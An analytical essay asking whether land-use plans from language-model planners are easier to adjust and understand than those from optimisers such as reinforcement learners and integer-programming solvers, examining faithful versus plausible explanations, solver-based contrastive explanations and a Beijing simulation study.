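# Are plans written by language models easier to adjust and understand than plans from black-box optimisers?

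## The claim and the two kinds of planning machine

Land-use planning is the branch of urban planning that decides how each piece of land in a town is used, such as for homes, a school, shops or a park. Planners have used computers for their maps since the 1970s, and researchers have tried for decades to make computers propose the layout too. Most of the programs they built are optimisers, which search for the plan that scores best on a measure someone has defined. Language-model planners have appeared in the last few years. In these, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, receives the planning task in words, sometimes with a map, and writes the plan, usually with reasons.

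In *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (January 2024), Zhou, Lin and Li, three engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, claimed that language-model agents (copies of a model with instructions to play a planner or a resident) provide "adjustable and inclusive solutions with natural language reasoning". They wrote that earlier tools pursue fixed numerical goals, lose sight of what particular residents need, and are "usually hard to adjust". These tools include evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, and two types of neural network that produce new layouts after training on examples. They added that people can examine the rationale of a language model's plan, which is hard with the other tools, and that a planner agent can set out "all motivations and reasons behind the planning decisions". However, they also acknowledge that researchers only partly understand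 the mechanisms behind a language model's abilities. Whether both statements can be right depends on how well an agent's stated reasons explain its plan.

### The land-use task

Zhou and Jin (2024) formally define the task in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, a companion paper from the same department. Roads divide a district into plots. Homes and some other plots keep their present use, and the rest count as vacant. A plan *P* assigns each vacant plot exactly one use from a permitted list, and it must assign each use *k* to at least a set number of plots, *s<sub>k</sub>*.

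Their main example is Huilongguan, a commuter district in the north of Beijing with about 85,000 residents on 3.74 square kilometres. It has 63 plots, 42 of them vacant, and each vacant plot can be assigned one of eight uses. The plan must include at least six plots each for schools, offices and recreation, four each for clinics, business and open space, and two each for hospitals and parks. These minimums take up 34 plots, leaving eight for any use. Before the minimums are applied, even this small district has 8<sup>42</sup> possible assignments, a 38-digit number.

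Ranking the plans that satisfy the constraints requires a score, and two scores recur in this literature. "Service" is the average share of basic services (education, medical care, work, shopping, entertainment) that lie within 500 metres of a home. "Ecology" is the share of residents, or in some versions of residential land, within 300 metres of a park or open space. In *CityPlanner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the general problem as finding the plan with the highest score *S*(*P*) among all plans that satisfy the constraints. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the problem ignores land ownership, development costs and the higher-level plans that bind a real district, so its solutions are closer to sketches than to plans a council could adopt.

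### How optimisers plan

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. It is "deep" when a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called weights, makes the choices. In a simple version from *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Wang and Sun, 2026), the program visits the plots in a fixed order and picks a use for each. The *state* is the map so far, the *action* is the use it picks, and the *reward* is a number that measures how good the result is. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training improves it.

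Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) built the planner presented in the 2024 claim as the strongest rival, and describe it in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*. The planner places land uses in a fixed order, with hospitals first and open space last, and a network selects the location for each one. It represents the district as a graph whose nodes are plots, road segments and junctions, with an edge between any two that touch. Each step runs as follows.

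1. The program reads the state: the graph, the use it has to place now, and running totals for every use.
2. A filter, the action mask, strikes out unreasonable places, such as the middle of a vacant block with no road.
3. The policy network gives every remaining edge a score *s* and converts the scores into probabilities, each edge receiving *e<sup>s</sup>* divided by the sum of that quantity over all edges.
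4. The program draws one edge according to these probabilities, and a set of hand-written rules cuts a new plot at that spot. The map has changed, and the next step begins.

The reward is zero until the last use is in place, and then it is α × Service + Ecology. The designers choose α to set how much service counts relative to greenery. A second network, the value network, predicts this final reward from a half-finished map. If a choice leads to a better result than predicted, training adjusts the weights to make that choice more probable, and if the result is worse, less probable. Zheng and colleagues ran through more than a million plans for each district in about 48 hours and discarded those that missed the required numbers. After training, the program takes the most probable place at each step and finishes a plan in under a second.

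People can inspect much of this. They can read the one-line reward formula, the mask and the order of uses. With the software, they can also print the network's weights and replay the plan step by step, with the probability of each place the network could have chosen. But none of this explains why the clinic went east of the railway rather than west. The formula shaped the weights over a million trials, and the weights produced the choice in a way nobody can follow. Such a planner is a black box in this sense, although its objective is public.

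Whether it is hard to adjust is less clear. Four months before the 2024 claim, Zheng and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that claim, described their planner as one that "can be flexibly adjusted to various planning concepts and styles". If a user asks for eight schools instead of four, the trained network produces a new plan without further training. A new kind of request, such as clustering recreation around a certain point, required an extra term in the reward and another round of training. Residents at a public meeting cannot make that change themselves, though a programmer can in a few days.

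*Computational Intelligence based Land-use Allocation Approaches for Mixed Use Areas* (Aosaf, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025) applies evolutionary search, which needs no neural network, to 1,290 plots in Dhaka. The search starts with 100 variants of the existing land use, each with a quarter of the plots changed. To choose each parent, the program draws two plans at random and keeps the better one. It then makes new plans by swapping the uses of some plots between pairs of parents (crossover) and changing a few at random (mutation), and repeats the cycle. The two objectives are compatibility between neighbouring plots and land value, and a constraint limits how far the total floor space of any use can move from its current figure.

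Here people can read the objectives and constraints, and there are no learned weights. One could trace a plan's whole ancestry, but it would be a long list of random swaps that happened to survive. The only reason for a shop on a given plot is that plans with a shop there tended to score better. That explains little, but people can check it by moving the shop and recomputing the score to see what was lost. The same check works on a reinforcement learner's plan.

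An integer-programming solver works directly on equations. In *Walkability Optimization*, Huang and Khalil (2022) used one to place new grocery stores, restaurants and schools in 31 Toronto neighbourhoods, a problem closely related to the land-use task. The whole number *y<sub>ja</sub>* is the number of amenities of type *a* on site *j*. The model limits the total number of each type across all sites, and the total number of amenities on each site to that site's capacity. The solver maximises the average walkability of the homes. Adding a rule means adding a line to the model, and *Optimal Placement of Nature-Based Solutions for Urban Challenges* (2025) includes a budget and a list of forbidden cells this way in a similar model for green features on a city grid.

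Unlike evolutionary methods, solvers compute a bound, a score that no plan can beat. The solver gets it by first letting the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, has a small example in which lower scores are better. The fractional answer scores 54, so no whole-number answer can score below 54. One whole-number answer scores 72, so the best score lies between 54 and 72, and it turns out to be 66. Once the solver closes the gap between the bound and the best plan it has found, it has proved that this plan is the best one under the stated objective. Evolutionary methods provide no such proof, and Huang and Khalil point out that they lack convergence guarantees.

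Proving that a plan is the best possible gets harder as the problem grows. In the harder version of the Toronto problem, where residents want a choice of restaurants, the solver proved its answer best in 97 of 99 cases in the smallest neighbourhoods and in none of 27 in the largest. For six of those 27, it found no workable plan within five hours. Still, "black box" is a poor description of the solver. Its search may run through millions of steps that nobody reads, but the objective and every constraint are written out, and a reader can see from the bound how much better any other plan could be. Zhou and colleagues do not mention solvers in their list of hard-to-adjust tools.

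### How a language-model planner plans

A language model is also a neural network, trained on a huge amount of text to predict how text continues. Zhou and Jin print the whole exchange between their program and the model, so readers can follow a plan from request to revision.

The prompt, the text given to the model, begins by assigning the model (a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images) the role of an expert in urban planning. It includes a map with numbered plots and a written description of each. Plot 1, for instance, covers 74,500 square metres at the southern end of the district, next to a subway station, with homes on three sides. The prompt then lists guidelines written by human experts: schools should be away from main roads and subway stations, shops should be near the stations, and large hospitals should be on main roads. The minimum numbers come after the guidelines. The model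 has to choose a use for every plot, give a brief explanation, and check that the totals are right.

The model's answer is a list in which Plot 1 becomes a business area ("near subway station"), Plot 2 becomes a school ("away from main roads"), and Plot 5 becomes a clinic because the surrounding homes can reach it easily. The answer ends with a count of each use.

The planner then gets feedback on its plan. Zhou and Jin created 1,000 simulated residents, each a language model with a profile (age, schooling, family, perhaps a sick relative) and a home address. Fifty at a time, they comment on the plan for their part of the district over three rounds, and the planner receives a summary and revises the plan. Zhou and colleagues' version adds an automatic check that describes any missed minimum in a sentence and sends it back to the planner. The word "inclusive" in their claim comes from this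 feedback procedure. Because the planner and the residents communicate in ordinary language, real residents could replace the simulated ones.

In one revision, some residents had asked for a school on plot 19 and a clinic on plot 20. The revised plan puts a clinic on plot 19. The stated reason is that a hospital stands nearby and a clinic would provide more local care without clustering large medical facilities. The request for a clinic on plot 20 is then refused because plot 19 has one. So the residents who wanted a clinic got it one plot away, and those who wanted a school on plot 19 did not get it there, for a reason that has little to do with schools. A reader of such a record can spot this and object to it, which no printout from the reinforcement learner would have made possible.

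Practice has changed since 2024, and current models often write long intermediate steps, called reasoning text or a chain of thought, before they answer. Many also use tools. Zhang and colleagues' system reads files of city data, writes a plan, runs a separate program that checks the constraints and returns a score, and then revises the plan. They reject using a language model alone as a "black-box planner", partly because the model they tested met the constraints of the land-use task in 22% of cases with text only, against 96% with tools. Yong and colleagues' system combines the two kinds of machine. A language model recommends uses for each plot, and the program raises the probability that a reinforcement learner will pick them.

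A person using a language-model planner can read the prompt, the guidelines, the comments, the stated reasons and the plan. They cannot inspect the computation in the weights, which is as opaque as the reinforcement learner's and far larger, so a language model is also a black box by the ordinary definition. Zhou and Jin's prompt also leaves the trade-offs between goals unstated. It specifies a convenient and comfortable district, but not how much a park is worth relative to a clinic. The optimiser's α may be crude, but it is a number that a council could debate.

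### Three questions in one claim

A plan is *adjustable* if the planner can make the changes people ask for, leave the rest of the plan intact and still meet its constraints. If the planner responds to a request for one clinic by reshuffling a dozen other plots, or by leaving the district a school short, it has not usefully adjusted the plan. A planning process is *transparent* if people can inspect and check its goals, its constraints and the grounds for each choice.

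The other two terms apply to explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the choice. For example, the reason given for the school on plot 2 is that the plot is "away from main roads", which is sensible and repeats a guideline in the prompt almost word for word. Suppose the model would have put a school there even if the map had shown a main road along the plot's edge, simply because schools come first in the list of permitted uses and plot 2 was near the top of the list of plots. The explanation would then be plausible but not faithful. This supposition is hypothetical, and Zhou and Jin ran no test that would show whether anything like it happened. A full printout of the reinforcement learner's weights and scores is the opposite case, because it is perfectly faithful but hardly anyone would call it an explanation.

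The 2024 claim combines three questions: whether people can change the plan, whether they can understand it, and whether the explanation is true of the process that produced it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The reinforcement learner accepts a new number of schools immediately but gives no reasons. The language model's note on plot 2 is easy to understand whether or not it is true. Even a false note might help residents debate whether the plot suits a school, but it would not be evidence of how the model will treat the next plot.

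The questions also call for different tests. To test the first, researchers can ask for a change and compare the plans before and after. To test the second, they can give people the plan and its reasons and see what those people can then predict, correct or explain to others. The third is the hardest to settle, because reading the explanation more closely does not help. Researchers have to change what the model was told, or examine what happens inside it, and see whether the choice changes as the stated reason implies.

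## The argument for language-model plans, and replies to it

Zhou and colleagues made their 2024 claim in a few sentences, but it contains separate arguments about inspecting a plan, revising it and explaining it to the public. Each argument depends on a premise they do not state.

The argument about inspection has four premises.

1. People need to know the grounds for a plan's choices before they can judge it, and a map does not show them.
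2. An optimiser returns a map and a score, but no grounds.
3. A language-model planner returns a map with written grounds.
4. The written grounds are what led the model to its choices.

If all of this is true, people can inspect a language model's plan more thoroughly than an optimiser's. Few would deny that people need to see the grounds for a plan, and anyone can read the model's written grounds in the exchange that Zhou and Jin printed. The claim that optimisers offer no grounds is true of some optimisers but not others. The unstated premise is that the model's explanation is faithful, meaning that the written grounds led the model to its choices.

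The argument about revision is that residents can ask a language model for changes in their own words. Residents often find out what they want only when they see a draft, and may then say that the school is too far from the flats or that the park is on the wrong side of the railway. An optimiser can use such a request only after a specialist has turned it into a constraint or a new term in the objective. The argument assumes that a model which accepts a request will also adjust the plan properly.

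The argument about explanation is that language models help councils account for their plans. A council must justify its plan to people who had no part in making it, and in many places the law requires it to give reasons. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes the general point that people can question and challenge a decision only if someone can explain its rationale. A language model gives its reasons in ordinary language, so officials can pass them on to residents. This helps only if the reasons stand up to challenge. If a resident asks why the clinic is not on another plot, "it is easy to reach" is not a good enough answer, because it could be said of almost any plan and the resident needs a reason specific to this one.

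### Two longer versions of the case

Two articles from 2025 develop the case further. *Urban planning in the era of large language models* is by Zheng, who led the work on the 2023 reinforcement learner, Xu and colleagues, including Lin and Li, who co-wrote the 2024 claim. They mainly criticise earlier planning programs for being narrow, since small models trained on data for one task deal with only a few aspects of a city. They argue that language models draw on many fields at once, from geography to economics. The models can also develop a layout from a concept such as the 15-minute city, where people reach basic services within a quarter of an hour on foot or by bicycle. Residents and planners can then refine a plan together by talking to the model over several rounds. Only this last advantage concerns adjusting or understanding plans.

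Zheng, Xu and colleagues found that the largest version of the language model Qwen2 did better than the top 10% of human planners on questions about planning concepts from the qualifying exams for professional planners. They also found that simulated residents of two communities, in New York and Chicago, visited much the same places as real residents. These results suggest that a language model could be useful in a planning office, but they do not show that people can adjust or understand its plans.

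Their proposed workflow also complicates the argument about inspection. A language model writes the concept for a district, and an image-generating model draws the layout from it. The written reasons therefore cover only the concept, not the details of where things go, which the image model determines. The article ends by conceding that planners may doubt the "interpretability" and "transparency" of plans made this way, qualities presented as advantages in the 2024 claim, and it leaves the remedy to future research.

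In *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI*, Yang, Li and Biljecki (2025) compare "statistical learning" systems, which learn decision patterns from past data, with "reasoning agents", which are language models that write out their reasoning and use tools. They argue that planning decisions apply values, must obey rules and need public justification, and that statistical learning alone cannot provide any of these. Their comparison covers nine decision tasks.

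| Decision task | What both kinds of system do well | What only reasoning agents do well (rating of statistical learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable allocation of resources | Repeat past allocations | Apply equity principles (limited); challenge unjust patterns (not supported) |
| New planning situations | Transfer similar patterns | Reason from first principles (not supported) |
| Competing values | Learn stakeholders' preferences | Deliberate on which values come first (not supported) |
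| Zoning compliance | Detect likely violations | Guarantee zero violations (not supported) |
| Many constraints at once | Find workable solutions | Verify that a plan meets every constraint (limited) |
| Contradictory rules | None | Flag the conflict (limited); resolve it by legal reasoning (not supported) |
| Justifying a decision to the public | Provide recommendations | Write a readable rationale (limited) |
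| Explaining chains of cause and effect | Predict outcomes | Trace cause and effect (not supported) |
| "What if" questions | Simulate other outcomes | Explain why the outcome would differ (not supported) |

Yang and colleagues give reasoning agents the top rating for all 19 abilities in the nine tasks, and statistical learning the top rating for eight. These ratings are their own judgement in a position paper, and are not based on an experiment. The comparison also leaves out solvers, which do not learn from past decisions and which satisfy every constraint in their model whenever they return a plan. The framework itself relies on a program of this kind. After the language model drafts its proposals, a symbolic checker tests each one against the rules and discards those that fail. The checker provides the guarantee of zero violations, which covers only the rules that someone has encoded.

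Their formal definition of the task is more careful than the table. A planning context *C* consists of spatial data, planning knowledge and input from stakeholders. The agent looks for a plan *p* and a reasoning chain *r* that maximise

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* · *o<sub>i</sub>*(*p*), subject to *h*(*p*) = true for every hard constraint *h*,

where each *o<sub>i</sub>* measures one objective, such as equity, and stakeholders choose its weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. The reasoning chain has to satisfy a further condition:

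Valid(*r*) and Complete(*r*) and Traceable(*r*, *p*, *C*).

On a natural reading, the formula requires that the steps follow from one another, that none be missing, and that a reader be able to follow the chain from the context to the plan. These are good requirements, but the paper gives no procedure for checking whether a particular chain meets them. In the step-by-step algorithm, the model adds text to the chain at each phase, and the symbolic checker examines the plan but not the chain.

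Because the formula's score depends only on *p*, a program could also satisfy every condition by finding the best plan with a solver and then asking a language model to write a respectable chain of reasons for it. The formula's supporters presumably do not want to allow this. It would be ruled out if "traceable" meant that the chain actually produced the plan, but Yang and colleagues do not say that it means this.

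The paper's proposed measure of reasoning quality is weaker still. It is a weighted sum of coherence, completeness and traceability, so a high score for one can make up for a low score for another. It replaces validity with coherence, which people are to rate from 1 to 5, and a coherence rating measures whether an explanation is plausible. The paper lists among its open challenges that language models can produce "plausible but invalid reasoning". The arguments about inspection and explanation both depend on this problem being solvable.

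### What a solver can explain

The first reply to the case for language models is that "black box" covers systems with little in common. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. A reinforcement learner's network fits the first meaning. A solver working on a published model is harder to classify, although Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, count commercial solvers among black-box methods. Even specialists can find optimisation technology opaque. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for a living, and took their title from one description of the technology.

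However, people can question a plan without following the search that found it. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (2022) points out that, for a large class of hard problems, one can quickly check whether a proposed solution meets the constraints and how good it is, however long it took to find. A resident who doubts a plan mostly wants to know how some other plan would compare.

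There is some evidence that people ask this kind of question, but it comes from automated planning, which deals with sequences of actions, rather than from land use. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people animated plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of all the questions had the form "why A rather than B?". To answer such a question, their system turns it into a constraint that forces B, adds the constraint to the model, solves the problem again and shows the two plans side by side. The user can then accept one or ask for something else.

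An invented example shows what a resident gains from this. Three vacant plots, A, B and C, must take one clinic, one school and one park. The table gives the number of households each facility would serve on each plot.

| | Plot A | Plot B | Plot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 30 | 22 | 5 |
| School | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Park | 35 | 25 | 10 |

Plot A is the best site for all three facilities, so two of them must go elsewhere. There are six possible plans. The total counts households separately for each facility, so a household near two facilities counts twice.

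| Clinic on | School on | Park on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 |
| A | C | B | 30 + 5 + 25 = 60 |
| B | A | C | 22 + 40 + 10 = 72 |
| B | C | A | 22 + 5 + 35 = 62 |
| C | A | B | 5 + 40 + 25 = 70 |
| C | B | A | 5 + 10 + 35 = 50 |

The best plan puts the clinic on B, the school on A and the park on C. Suppose a resident asks, "Why not a park on A?" Two plans have the park there, and the better one scores 62, ten less than the best plan. The answer can also include the reasons for the difference: the park would serve 25 more households, the school would have to move to C and serve 35 fewer, and the clinic would stay where it is.

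The answer is exact because the solver can prove that it has found the best total both with the request and without it. One could also rerun a reinforcement learner or an evolutionary search with the park fixed on A, but part of any difference between the totals might be due to luck in the search. A solver has the same problem when it cannot finish, as in the largest neighbourhoods that Huang and Khalil studied, but its bounds can still put limits on the true difference.

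Sensitivity analysis measures how the best plan changes when the numbers behind it change. The totals above count a household near a park as equal to a household near a school or clinic, and a council may disagree. If we multiply the park figures by a weight *w*, the park stays on C as long as *w* is below about 1.13. Between 1.13 and 1.8, the best plan has the park on B and the clinic on C, and above 1.8 the park moves to A. So a resident who wants the park on A and accepts the household figures is in effect claiming that a household near a park should count for at least 1.8 households near a school or clinic, which is a claim people can usefully debate.

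Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, describes a software library that produces reports of this kind. It shows which constraints are binding, meaning that they stop the score from going higher, tests whether the plan survives small changes in the data, and solves the problem again with a limit loosened or removed. It also reports shadow prices, a classical measure of the value of loosening a limit slightly. Fellahi warns that these can mislead, because solvers may return different values for the same problem, or return an error or a meaningless zero. In the example of the three plots, a second plot exactly like A would raise the best total by 25, to 97, while losing A would lower it by 40, to 32, with the school left out. A solver can therefore correctly give the value of plot A as 25, 40 or something in between. For most whole-number problems, a solver has no reliable shadow price to report,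 and the safe course is to change the limit and solve again.

A related kind of answer, the counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change in the data that would have produced the result someone wanted. In the example, if a park on A served 45 households instead of 35, a plan with the park there would tie for best. Goerigk and colleagues imagine a district asking why it has no health centre and learning that it would have one if its population were 10% higher. Contrastive answers need only one more run of the solver, but finding the smallest change is generally harder than solving the original problem, and exact methods fail on problems of realistic size. In each of two sets of tests, a faster approximate method from Goerigk and colleagues found no explanation for nine of 50 facility-location problems, and nobody yet knows how close its other answers come to the smallest change. The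 claim that solvers can be used to explain their plans is therefore strong when someone asks why a particular plan wasn't chosen, but much weaker when they ask what would have to be different to get the result they wanted.

### Readable reasons from an opaque machine

A language model's computation is also opaque, but supporters of language-model plans could reply that nobody needs to read the weights if the model writes out its reasons. Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes is relevant here, although it concerns predictive models, such as those that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and explanations from a second, simpler model.

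Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users do not know which cases those are. An explanation can also reproduce the black box's results while citing the wrong factors. Journalists at ProPublica modelled the scores of COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal record, which such programs do use.

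The parallel with language models is imperfect. A self-explanation comes from the same network as the plan, and a model that writes its reasons first can draw on them when it writes the plan. The stated reasons may well influence the plan, which an explanation fitted afterwards cannot do. Tests on the model are needed to find out whether they did.

Rudin instead recommends using a model simple enough to be its own explanation. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Goerigk and colleagues describe optimisation research that borrows this idea by replacing the solver's answer with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a solution. They note that the simplification may make the solution somewhat worse. For land use, a short program could apply the guidelines in Zhou and Jin's prompt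 in a fixed order. Its plans would be cruder than GPT-4's, but "away from main roads" would be a faithful reason because the program would have applied that rule.

Another reply is that residents can dispute a stated objective, for example by arguing that the weight on parks is too low or that the household figures are out of date. Zhou and Jin's prompt sets no weights, so a park on plot A could mean that the model gives parks a high weight, follows a guideline, or repeats a pattern from its training text. Residents can dispute the sentence attached to each plot, but they have no general rule to dispute. If they asked the model what weights it used, they would still need to know whether the answer was faithful. Yang and colleagues seem to accept the point, since their formula has stakeholders set the weights explicitly.

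However, a stated objective can also mislead. Goerigk and colleagues warn that proof of optimality can give "a false sense of explainability", because two reasonable models of the same real problem can have different best solutions. The proof that 72 is the highest total does not show whether adding up households in this way is the right way to judge a plan.

### What residents can use

Supporters of language models have a good answer to much of this, and part of it comes from operations research, the field that builds optimisation models. In *Explainable Optimization*, Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) argue that others in the field have confused diagnostic power with explanatory value. Shadow prices and sensitivity reports help the people who build a model but mean little to a nurse who questions her shift or a patient whose operation has been delayed. Aydın and colleagues distinguish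 the model's owner, the operator who works with its output, the oversight body that audits it and the people affected by it, and they think each needs a different explanation. The affected people want to know whether the result is fair and what they could do about it. A counterfactual can be useless to them, because residents who learn that their district needed 10% more people cannot act on it.

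*A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2024) adds that people may reject a provably optimal solution just because they see the software as a black box. Contrastive explanations can help with acceptance, at least in experiments outside land use. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) reports that people became more satisfied with an optimiser's solution after reading such explanations, although people can be satisfied with an explanation they have not understood.

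All this supports giving residents explanations in plain language, but it does not show that a language model should make the plan. Aydın and colleagues give the example of a driver who expected route A and is told that route B was chosen because of roadworks on A. The explanation is good because the roadworks did change the optimiser's answer, even though it contains no mathematics. A clerk or a language model could write it from the optimiser's output. Some systems already use a language model to pass people's requests to an optimiser.

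The other part of the answer, which is harder to deal with, is that many things people value in a plan are difficult to score. Specialists in optimisation have said so for half a century. *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, an article from 1976, attributes the poor reception of formal optimisation to the "fuzzy constraints and vague multiple objectives" of public problems. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argues that if a model omits something important, it may rank the best plan as inferior, so that no amount of optimising will find it. Objectives also take a long time to settle. The model builders whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed start from vague and sometimes contradictory descriptions of the problem, and return to their clients repeatedly, often with a draft solution, to find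 out what the goal is. Most residents never take part in such conversations, but a language-model planner could let them have one.

Brill's remedy was to keep the optimiser and use it to produce several plans. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) applied this to land use in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. They observed that a planning model often has many solutions with nearly the same score that look completely different on the ground, and that some may be much better on matters the model leaves out. Their method accepts a slightly lower score and searches for a plan as different as possible from those already found. With the three plots, accepting a score two points lower is enough to find the plan that scores 70. That plan keeps the school on A but swaps the park and the clinic, so the park serves 25 households instead of 10 and the clinic serves 5 instead of 22. Residents could reasonably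 prefer either plan.

The approach is still in use, mostly in energy planning. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), on power grids, gives political favour as an example of a preference that is hard to put into an equation. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used interviews with stakeholders to guide the search for alternatives and to rank 691 of them. So values that are hard to score are a reason not to accept a single best plan, but people can still choose among an optimiser's plans for reasons that are not in its equations. The method cannot identify the missing value, so someone has to look at the alternatives and notice that one is better for, say, the elderly.

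A language model can raise such a point unprompted. Suppose it puts the park on A and writes, "older residents live near A". A resident learns something from this that the household totals leave out. She can check it against the census and decide whether she agrees that older people should come first. But she does not learn that the school would serve 35 fewer households because the park is on A. Older residents are also as good a reason for a clinic on A as for a park. And she cannot tell from the sentence whether the model would have put the park on B if the older residents had lived there.

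The solver's answer has the opposite gaps. It shows that a park on A would make the plan ten worse on the council's count, who would gain and lose, and how much more a park would have to matter before the plan changed. If she replies that older people live near A, the solver can't take them into account until someone adds them to the model. A council with both answers could tell her that it knows how much would be lost by putting a park on A and thinks the benefit to older residents is worth it. That would justify the decision better than either answer alone. It wouldn't matter who or what first thought of the older residents, because the council would be giving its own reason for its own decision.

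## Simulated comparisons of land-use plans

Most experiments with language-model planners and optimisers compare their plans rather than the reasons for them. Researchers run both kinds of planner on the same district and score the plans on the same measures. Zhou and Jin ran the comparison that later studies build on, using two Beijing districts and language models that simulated the residents. Their language-model planner did better on the scores based on residents' stated needs. How much that result shows depends largely on which planners were given information about those needs.

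### The Beijing experiment

The first district was Huilongguan. The second was Dahongmen, in the south of the city, which grew haphazardly and was once the largest clothing wholesale centre in North China. About 73,000 people live there on 5.17 square kilometres, and 42 of its 70 plots count as vacant. Meeting the minimum numbers for required uses takes 32 of these plots, including seven for schools and six for open spaces, and leaves ten for any use.

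The ages, schooling and family sizes of the 1,000 simulated residents in each district follow the census. Among them, Zhou and Jin included ten old people living alone, ten families with a sick member, and 50 each of parents, families with schoolchildren, migrants to Beijing and office workers. GPT-3.5 played the residents. Before planning began, each resident listed the land uses they needed most, usually three to five. One group of residents then discussed the plan while the others listened, an arrangement facilitators call a fishbowl.

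Four scores measure the plans. Let *d*(*m*, *k*) be the straight-line distance in metres from resident *m*'s home to the nearest plot with use *k*, and let **1**[ ] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. With *M* residents and *K* kinds of service,

Service = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> **1**[*d*(*m*, *k*) < 500]

Ecology = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> **1**[home of *m* lies within 300 metres of a park or open space]

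The other two scores use the residents' lists. If *N<sub>m</sub>* is the list of resident *m* and |*N<sub>m</sub>*| its length, that resident's satisfaction is

*S<sub>m</sub>* = (1/|*N<sub>m</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*k* in *N<sub>m</sub>*</sub> **1**[*d*(*m*, *k*) < 500]

Satisfaction is the average of *S<sub>m</sub>* over all residents, and Inclusion is the average over the marginalised groups only.

In one of the printed exchanges, a woman of 40 needs a school, a clinic and a recreation area. Her prompt lists the plots within 500 metres of her home, which include two schools and a recreation area but no clinic, so *S<sub>m</sub>* is 2/3. When the program asks for her opinion, she says she is satisfied. She then reads a summary in which another resident wants a clinic on plot 3 and a recreation area on plot 9, and she backs both requests "to support the requests of my neighbors". Plot 3 is not on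 her list, so a clinic there would leave her score at 2/3. Plot 9 is a park, and the only green space on the list within 300 metres of her home. If the planner turned it into a recreation area, her satisfaction would stay the same and she would probably drop out of the Ecology count.

Zhou and Jin compared their planner with six alternatives. One assigns uses at random. A centralised rule favours plots near the middle of the district, and a decentralised rule favours plots far from others with the same use. A set-cover method takes each use in turn and looks for the plots that serve the most ground. For the fifth, eight professional planners from Britain and China did the task by hand. The sixth is Zheng and colleagues' reinforcement learner, trained to maximise Service and Ecology. The table's row for random plans comes from Zhou and colleagues' earlier report on the same districts, from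 a month before.

| Planner | Service: Huilongguan | Dahongmen | Ecology: Huilongguan | Dahongmen | Satisfaction: Huilongguan | Dahongmen | Inclusion: Huilongguan | Dahongmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.491 | 0.690 | 0.505 | 0.664 | 0.708 | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Centralised | 0.654 | 0.562 | 0.364 | 0.393 | 0.578 | 0.516 | 0.560 | 0.538 |
| Decentralised | 0.709 | 0.743 | 0.455 | 0.518 | 0.678 | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.706 |
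| Set cover | 0.682 | 0.584 | 0.439 | 0.464 | 0.653 | 0.587 | 0.657 | 0.621 |
| Professionals | 0.756 | 0.717 | 0.468 | 0.527 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.475 | 0.544 |
| Reinforcement learner | 0.773 | 0.671 | 0.747 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.566 | 0.716 | 0.605 |
| Language model | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.787 | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.790 |

The language model scored highest on Satisfaction and Inclusion in both districts. The reinforcement learner scored highest on Ecology in both districts and on Service in Huilongguan. In Dahongmen it scored very high on Ecology but poorly on Service, and a larger α in its reward would have shifted this trade-off.

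The random plans score surprisingly well on Satisfaction. They match the reinforcement learner's plans in Huilongguan, score well above them in Dahongmen, and beat the professionals' plans in both. This would make sense if neither the reinforcement learner nor the professionals were aiming for Satisfaction. One of the figures may also be wrong, because Service and Satisfaction count many of the same facilities within the same distance, yet in Huilongguan the random plans have by far the worst Service and tie for second on Satisfaction.

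The professionals' scores are also hard to interpret because they differ sharply between the two reports. Their Inclusion score in Huilongguan falls from 0.714 in the January report to 0.475 in the February one, and their Satisfaction score in Dahongmen falls from 0.750 to 0.631. Both reports describe a team of eight with the same background, and the February report does not explain the change. The language model's lead over the professionals on Satisfaction in Dahongmen is 0.034 on the January figures and 0.147 on the February figures. The evidence that the model does better than human experts is therefore weak, at least on the size of its lead.

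The more serious problem is that the language model and the reinforcement learner were working towards different goals. Each resident's prompt contained the list of needs. The residents argued from their lists, the planner revised the plan in response, and Zhou and Jin then scored the plan against the same lists, which the reinforcement learner never received. These needs are short lists of land uses, which an optimiser can use, so the omission is hard to defend on the grounds that only a language model can take in what people say they need.

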